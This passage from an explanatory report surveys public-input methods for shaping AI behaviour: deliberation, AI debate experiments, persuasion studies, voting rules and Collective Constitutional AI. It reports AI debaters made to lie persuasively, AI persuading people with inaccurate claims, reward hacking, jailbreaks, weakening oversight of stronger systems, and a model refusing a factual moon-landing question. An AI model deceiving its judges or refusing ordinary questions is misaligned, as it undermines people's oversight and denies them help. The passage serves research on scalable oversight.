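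A biased briefing would affect every group. In the 2023 forum, an advisory committee vetted the materials, and participants could question competing experts. This should catch obvious errors, but the only way to measure the remaining bias, if any, would be to give random groups different briefings. Vetting also can't correct a narrow agenda. Meta's participants discussed how humanlike chatbots should be and which sources chatbots should use, but not whether companies should build them. In every country, more participants thought AI had a positive impact after the event than before. They may have learned more about its benefits, or spending a weekend on a technology company's questions may have made the technology seem more acceptable. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) suggests looking outside the technology industry for other forms of participation. *Let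 The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments.

An AI mediator could influence participants through the way it words their common position. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side of an issue moved further towards that side, and found no significant relationship. But this check could miss a slant that was the same for every group, because the groups might all shift together, as they did on prisons and asylum. A stronger test would compare these groups with others that discussed the same questions with human mediators or a different model. AI can help without changing anyone's position, at least in a smaller role. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people an assistant that suggested how to phrase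 their messages in political arguments. Their partners reported better conversations, and neither side's policy views changed.

### What deliberation costs

Suppose a weekend forum pays each participant $150 for ten hours and asks them to judge 38 proposals, as in 2023. Each answer then costs about $4 in payments to participants, compared with 55 cents on a random-sample panel that pays $11 for 20 comparisons. The organisers must also pay for experts, briefings and recruitment. In 2023, YouGov interviewed more than ten people for every one who deliberated.

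Each answer also provides less information, because people who have talked together tend to give similar answers. The design effect for many answers from one person applies here too. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 400 participants provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

With an AI mediator, the main cost is still participants' time. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments discussed three questions in about an hour, which at the same hourly rate is $5 an answer. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, which would bring back all the problems of simulated respondents. Platforms such as Polis take less time because participants only vote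 on one another's short statements, but voting doesn't require them to engage with the reasons behind the statements.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying conflict as Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of combining mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation. A developer collecting preference data can avoid part of this difficulty by dividing the work into two stages.

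### Principles from a few, cases from many

In the first stage, a small random sample deliberates and writes principles. For the business plan, it might decide that an assistant should ask before criticising, except when the user could suffer a serious loss. In the second stage, a large random sample judges particular cases in which details such as the size of the loss vary at random, as in a choice experiment. The judgements show what the principle means in practice, for example whether people consider $2,000 a serious loss.

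Paying for 200 deliberators at $150 each and 10,000 panel surveys at $11 each would cost $140,000 and produce a set of principles and 200,000 judgements. Collecting all the judgements through deliberation would cost about $800,000, at $4 each. The saving is worthwhile only if the deliberators can foresee the kinds of case that matter. They should therefore discuss some difficult cases before they write anything, and see a first round of the larger sample's judgements before they finish.

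The two groups will sometimes disagree. Suppose the deliberators want the assistant to ask first, but most of the larger sample want an immediate warning. The larger sample may have missed an argument that the deliberators heard, or the deliberators may have talked one another into an unusual view. Researchers can test this by showing a random half of the larger sample the strongest arguments from both sides before it judges the cases. If that half's judgments are closer to the deliberators' principle than the other half's, missing arguments probably explain much of the disagreement. If they aren't, the developer should send the conflicting cases back to the deliberators, and perhaps to a second group that hasn't seen the first group's conclusions.

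The closest existing example seems to be the 2025 forum on AI agents. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project describes developing a round of its Global Dialogues survey with the forum to ask about trust in agents. This combined a survey with deliberation, but in a full two-stage design, the survey would also test the principles that the deliberators wrote.

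## Testing people as judges of questions they cannot answer alone

Discussion can correct a respondent who misread an interest rate, because someone else in the group or on the expert panel will probably notice. This stops working when an AI system knows more than anyone who could check it. Suppose an assistant writes the business plan itself, with hundreds of linked assumptions about suppliers, taxes and demand, and respondents have ten minutes to compare two versions. They will probably pick the one that looks sounder. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people can't tell true answers from false ones, training on their choices teaches a model to sound truthful. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

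People can often recognise a flaw that they could not have found themselves. Several proposals for scalable oversight rely on this ability, and researchers have tested debate on people more than any of the others.

### Debate and the judge it needs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems take turns defending different answers to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. Developers train the systems to win, much as they train systems to play Go, so a system is rewarded for telling the truth only if the judge favours its argument. The hypothesis, as stated in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, is that the argument most convincing to a human will give a true and useful answer. For this to hold, lying convincingly must be harder than refuting a lie.

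In a debate about a business plan, one debater might claim that the plan makes a profit in its first year. The other replies that the plan counts a loan as income and points to the line. A judge who would never have found that line can check it in seconds. The debate covers only a few of the possible arguments, but a skilled debater would have used a better reply if one existed, so a loss is evidence that the unused arguments would not have won either. This inference fails if the debaters are bad at predicting what will persuade the judge.

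Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves answers only if the judge is above some threshold of quality, and makes them worse if the judge is below it. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider gets help from the honest debater and reaches conclusions they could not have reached alone. But if a judge accepts any argument that flatters their prejudices, the debaters learn to supply such arguments. They call this only an intuition. The threshold could differ so much between questions that even good judges fall below it on many of them.

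### Designing a fair test

Developers want to use debate where nobody knows the answer, but researchers can test it only where somebody does. Irving and Askell list criteria for a good experimental task, including these:

- the researchers know the right answer independently of the debate;
- the wrong answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one in advance;
- the debaters know more than the judge;
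- neither debater has room to set out a complete proof;
- the judge can check some facts;
- nothing incidental, such as tone of voice or a slow reply, gives the liar away;
- there are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically reliable result.

Ideally, the task would also be realistic and test a known bias. The criteria conflict, since questions have to be hard for the judge but easy enough for the researchers to be sure of the answer, and experts on a subject may have little practice at lying about it. Skill at lying matters because the experiment is meant to test judges with the best possible debaters. If the honest side wins against a clumsy liar, researchers learn little about how judges would cope with a good one.

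Irving and Askell tried two tasks informally. In the first, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater told the truth and the other lied. They could draw rectangles on the hidden image to illustrate their claims, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence guaranteed to be true. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could show who was right. But the judge could undermine the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI system might not, so a win obtained this way would not be evidence about AI debaters.

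In the second task, experts in theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of computing problems are probably equal. To hide signs of lying, the organisers let a layperson take only a small part in the debate and then showed the transcript to other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been present believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know that this person had misunderstood the question, and so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. These were a handful of trials among colleagues, but they show that a debate can fail because of its format even when the judge can follow the argument.

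### The human experiments

The first large test used the simplest form of debate, a single turn. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. They supported each argument with quotations and earned larger bonuses for persuading judges of wrong answers. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. The researchers gave separate figures for about half of the questions. On these, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also saw the quotations, and 72% when they saw the arguments as well.

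One explanation was that the arguments did not answer each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes and kept only the better half of 32 judges, but the arguments still didn't help.

Michael and colleagues used similar questions, but their judges never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. After every round, they stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges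 were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the comparison was not fully controlled, as debates began months before consultancies and the participants changed in between. Judges also did better in debates when scored on their stated probabilities. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and left would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where confident mistakes lowered their average more than correct answers raised it.

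When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. As a consultant, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

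Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made AI debaters more persuasive by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and a model that did not know the right answer pick the most persuasive. Human judges, again without access to the story, did far better with debate than with no help, and better than with consultancy. In separate tests with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is the best evidence so far for the debate hypothesis, at least on this kind of question.

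But consultancy is an easy standard to beat. An ordinary assistant is usually right more than half the time, and Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that consultancy can encourage automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

Later studies moved from stories to facts that people may already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific sources. Debate made them more accurate than consultancy did, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical beliefs.

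In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with up to 100 words a turn for three turns, and each participant judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell slightly after a consultancy.

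| Study | What the judge could see | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | 73% | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for 5 minutes, quotations | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Certified quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Certified quotations only | 60% (no help), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
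| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 41% (before debate), 49% (after consultancy) | 58% |

The 16-point rise in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so part of the rise may only be a return to the level expected from guessing. The reported percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the final nine-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 15 points.

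### Missing information and missing ability

The studies differ most in what the judge lacked. Judges who benefited greatly from debate lacked the text of the story they were asked about. An honest debater could often quote the decisive lines, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. Debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Anyone who had read the story could answer the questions. Judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments could search the story themselves and already had the best quotations, so the arguments had less to add.

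Judges in Carro and colleagues' study had to weigh conflicting claims about an unfamiliar subject with nothing to check them against, because the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The task therefore failed one of Irving and Askell's criteria. In earlier experiments with AI judges that Carro and colleagues review, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. In those cases, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

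The results may also differ because judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments read fixed arguments, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges could ask questions and continue for several rounds. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to independently vary the use of certified quotations, judges' ability to ask questions and the number of rounds, while keeping the same kind of judge.

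Advanced AI will create both problems. A system might have read ten thousand pages of a company's records, in which case two debaters can show a judge the three pages that matter. It might also produce a forecast using a long chain of statistical reasoning that the judge may be unable to follow, even with every page available. There is fairly good evidence that debate helps with the first problem and very little that it helps people with the second. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments may be too complex for a judge to understand. They hope judges would then at least report that they are unsure, but even their practised judges were overconfident when they felt most certain.

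### AI systems can now play the debaters

Language models can now play the debaters, a role that required people in 2019. They wrote every argument in the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can win a full competitive policy debate. Researchers can therefore run thousands of debates without recruiting and training experts to lie.

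Researchers still have to make sure the AI lies well, because weak arguments for the false answer would make debate look safer than it is. Developers train commercial models to be truthful, so Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters would end up arguing the same position in different words. They therefore required the dishonest debater to stick to a consistent false account.

Developers can also replace the human judge with a model, but the results are mixed and don't show how well people judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate judged by AI may still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that it made models less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring than ordinary training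 on AI feedback did. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence from several games that oversight, including by debate, fails more often as the supervised system gets stronger.

### What happens when the AI argues better than any person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) shows the kind of persuasion judges will face. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 15 minutes and then rated the proposal again.

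Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

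The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were barely more likely to feel their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

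A person's verdict after talking to one AI system is therefore poor evidence that the system is right. The participants had no second AI to point out false claims, no certified quotations and no reward for accuracy, so the result doesn't refute the debate hypothesis. But it does make word limits essential to debate. If one side can make 37 claims and the other has 100 words to answer them, many falsehoods will go unchallenged. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words, partly to keep the amount of information equal between debate and consultancy. Researchers should test whether judges do worse as the limit rises.

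Researchers could also ask judges again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones, but a verdict that a judge abandons within a week is a doubtful basis for training a model.

### Finding and training better judges

Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges" instead of relying on average judges. They compare this to the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years. Their success came from particular methods and habits of thought, and their accuracy improved with practice and teamwork. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters measurably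 better a year or two later.

There is some evidence that people differ in this skill. Michael and colleagues' two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. But picking out the best scores afterwards exaggerates the difference. If each judged 18 debates, someone with average accuracy (84%) would get them all right about 4% of the time, so one perfect record among 19 people would be unremarkable. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, but the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.43. These experiments did not test whether people who are good at judging debates about stories are also good at judging debates about medicine or finance, which a developer would need to know.

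Training could at least prevent some simple mistakes. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A rule requiring a second round would prevent this. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, which might happen less often with practice. Practice alone raised the accuracy of Parrish and colleagues' workers by about four percentage points.

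A developer also needs a way to select judges without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 judges after a trial period, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Judges' confidence can also help identify which judgements are more likely to be correct. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61% of all judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence, which were about a quarter of the total. A developer could train only on the confident judgements and treat the other questions as unresolved.

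Combining the verdicts of several judges can also improve accuracy, but only if each judge is right more than half the time. The majority of three independent judges is right 66% of the time if each is right 61% of the time, but only 37% of the time if each is right 41% of the time. Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements after the debates and got 63% accuracy from simple votes and 65% from votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not help (63% before and 62% after), so it may be better to collect verdicts separately and count them.

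### Judging values without an answer key

Superforecasters are identified by checking their predictions against what happens, but no later event can establish whether the assistant should have warned the user about the business plan. One debater could argue for A, warning at once, and another for C, saying nothing, without either making a false statement. If A wins, the judge may have recognised the stronger reasons, or the debater for A may just have been more persuasive.

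Testing judges on factual questions with known answers doesn't show how well they judge questions of value. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions, and their judges began with no strong opinions about the stories used in the experiment. Someone who is good at spotting a misused quotation may be no better than anyone else at weighing candour against restraint. Selecting judges by how often they agree with the others is also much riskier on questions of value, because it would remove people who hold minority views. On factual questions, a judge who often disagrees with the others is probably careless.

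Debate rests on the hope that truth has an advantage because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found preliminary support for this idea in tests on subjective questions, where models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This tendency would help judges on a factual question if the model's beliefs were accurate, but on a question of values it would pull them towards whatever the model already favoured. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest a second bias, towards positions that come with many factual claims. This could favour A, whose debater can cite failure rates and typical losses, over C, which rests mainly on respect for what the user asked.

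Irving and Askell suggest a partial remedy based on a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers about 5,000 job applications with randomly assigned white- or African American-sounding names and found that the name affected the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should not matter, so researchers could test whether debate reduces its effect. The business plan allows similar tests. The share of judges who favour a warning should not depend on which copy of the model argues for it, which side speaks last or what the user is called. If it does, the developer should not train on the judges' verdicts, though judges who pass these tests could still be wrong.

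Researchers can also separate the factual parts of the question from the rest. Debaters can argue about how likely the plan is to fail and how users react to unrequested criticism, in front of judges who have done well on similar questions with known answers. A random sample of the public can then learn what those judges concluded and choose between A, B and C. People with good judgement about evidence would settle the facts without getting extra votes on what the assistant should do.

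## Combining the answers and turning them into model behaviour

Careful, well-informed people will still disagree about the business plan, and the developer has to turn their answers into one policy. Suppose 100 people rank the three options: the assistant warns the user at once (A), asks first (B), or stays silent (C). Sixty rank them A, B, C. The other forty dislike unrequested criticism and rank them B, C, A.

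Majority voting picks A, which beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. But the developer could also count how many pairwise comparisons each option wins:

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

B wins by this count. The answers are the same in both cases, so the aggregation rule the developer chooses determines what the assistant does. Counting pairwise wins ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place.

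Either result is defensible. A is most people's first choice but the last choice of forty people, while B is nobody's last choice. A developer who wants to give the most users their first choice should choose A, and one who wants to avoid annoying a large minority should choose B.

### Why a reward model can overrule the majority

Developers who fit a single Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's comparisons are implicitly using the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model ranks answers by Borda count if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the data are unlimited and the model can give each answer any score.

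Ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins, because of how developers fit the scores. If the model predicted fewer wins for an option than it actually had, raising that option's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score also has more predicted wins, because its chances are better against every opponent.

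For the 100 people above, the best-fitting scores are 0 for C, 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B:

| Pair | People who prefer the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions add up to the right number of wins (42 + 78 = 120 for A), but the model reverses the majority preference between A and B. Reinforcement learning would then train the assistant to ask first.

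The result also depends on which pairs the developer asks about. If nobody compares B with C, the best-fitting scores put A 0.41 above both, and A wins. A also wins if the developer leaves C off the list, even though C is nobody's first choice. Respondents can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 people who want a warning pretend to prefer silence to asking first, B's total falls to 119 and A wins with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport. Paid annotators who will never use the system have little reason to do so, but campaigners in a well-publicised vote might.

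*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three of five people like blue best but the Borda count picks red. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but it seems less so given that red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. A developer could choose the Borda count for that reason, but should say so.

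The proof describes an idealised reward model. Real ones score answers by their features, which can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues for models whose score is a weighted sum of features. Such a model can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. In their proof, the two answers are almost identical, so putting them in the wrong order barely affects the overall fit. RLHF doesn't always behave like a Borda count, though. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and another that developers can restore both properties by reweighting the data.

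Neither majority voting nor the Borda count measures how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, the chatbot leaves it out under both rules, although some of the other 20% may need the grant to afford college. Suppose mentioning the grant makes each well-off student worse off by 1 unit and each poorer student better off by 10. Students would then be better off by 1.2 units on average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other. They also warn that giving extra weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

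### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings has every property one might want. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions:

- the rule works for any set of individual rankings;
- it always produces a complete ranking with no cycles;
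- if everybody ranks A above B, so does the result;
- the order of A and B in the result depends only on how people order A and B.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions make one person a dictator, whose ranking prevails whatever anyone else thinks. The Borda count breaks the last condition, because people's views of C can change the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair meets that condition but can go round in a circle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

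| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Suppose 23 voters rank three options. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three reasonable voting rules pick three different winners. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

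*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train AI through RLHF while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. Arrow's theorem indeed doesn't single out one rule as correct, but equal treatment is still possible, since all three rules above count every voter equally. Conitzer and colleagues draw the more useful lesson that a developer has to give up the last condition and let other options affect the order of A and B. That leaves many rules, with known advantages and faults. The theorem also doesn't rule out giving different people different assistants.

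### Avoiding a single winner

Before choosing a rule, a developer can find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where the comparisons conflict. They tried this on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The conflict showed up in the scores even though the models were trained without labels for which criterion had been used. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

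They then used the ranges to counter jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That is useful for harmful requests, but in the business-plan case it would rule out a warning because forty people object.

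If the developer can tell the sixty from the forty, it can train a separate model for each group and give everyone their first choice. But it is hard to know which group a new user belongs to. Age, sex or politics would be a poor guide, because people who share these traits still disagree a good deal.

Letting users choose how the assistant behaves avoids having to guess what they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and app developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A user's manner may be enough to change the assistant's tone, but only an explicit instruction can change its commitment to truthfulness. The business plan's author could tell the assistant to be blunt. Someone still has to choose the defaults for users who say nothing, and user settings don't solve the problem when the consequences fall on other people,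 such as a lender who loses money on a bad plan and had no say in how the assistant responded to it.

Developers can also share out the results by chance. In an alternative to RLHF called Nash learning, they train a system to produce answers that people would prefer to those of any rival system. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule picks an option that beats every other one if one exists (A, for the 100 people above) and otherwise chooses at random, with calculated odds. The paper instead proposes a method that represents groups in proportion to their size, which might mean warning 60% of users and not the other 40%, whom the system would ask instead. Conitzer and colleagues think randomness could be fair on controversial questions, because any fixed answer leaves something out. They also suggest choosing several answers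 that together represent the voters and listing them all, which would work for a question about politics. Randomness is harder to defend for the business plan, because two people with identical plans and loans would get different treatment by luck.

Finally, a rule can reward agreement across groups. Polis, the platform on which people vote on one another's statements, sorts participants into groups by how they vote and calculates a score called group-aware consensus. The score is the product of the shares that agree in each group. Suppose there is a group of 80 people and another of 20:

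| Statement (invented) | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users at once | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Ask before criticising | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |

A simple vote ranks the warning first, while the consensus score ranks asking first by a wide margin. The consensus score protects minorities large enough to form a group. Like the Habermas Machine, it can favour vague statements, and it can drop a divisive question altogether.

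### From public votes to a trained model

The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic used this score to train a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *Collective Constitutional AI* and are unusually open about how many of the decisions they made themselves.

They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the company did not track. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

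Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought a written principle could not achieve. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot of the time could not do. An assistant that can send email can report it, so the organisers had excluded as unfeasible a question that now matters a good deal.

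Participants fell into two opinion groups. The organisers took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models. They chose this number to make training more likely to work and the models easier to compare. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which with two groups means about 85% agreement in each. The organisers acknowledge that no correct threshold exists. Each statement also received only about 140 votes on average. If the groups were the same size, 85% support within one of them has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance probably decided whether many statements were included.

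Next, three people merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging prevented an idea from counting more just because many people had submitted it, but it also discarded evidence of how much people cared. Participants had voted on the original statements, not on the merged and reworded versions.

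Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its standard constitution, using the Constitutional AI method and keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The models performed much alike:

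| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess and come from people who compared the models' answers. A 22-point gap means raters would choose the standard model's answer as more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on this measure in the abstract, but say in the text that the difference is barely statistically significant.

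On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories, including age, disability and race. On a test that compares a model's opinions with those of Americans, it was two to three points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. If so, the model was doing what participants had asked, and the test was a poor measure of whether it respected their wishes. However, it was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

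These results show that changing the document changed the model, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed the principles. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, as honesty and respect for the user's request do in the case of the business plan.

### From rankings to changes in the Model Spec

OpenAI started from particular cases instead of general statements. In the CoVal study, roughly 1,000 participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, and *Collective alignment* (2025) describes what the company did next. OpenAI had already drawn on pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an earlier revision of its Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

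To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model that reads the document and ranks the same four answers by how well they follow it. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

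The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. The Model Spec leaves many cases open, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, and again with a few of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, we could learn little about the Model Spec from that figure.

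OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the text, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, the researcher-led method would be impractical with a million participants, because a researcher couldn't read all their explanations.

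The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned changes to products and risks that participants could not see in single answers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the decisions:

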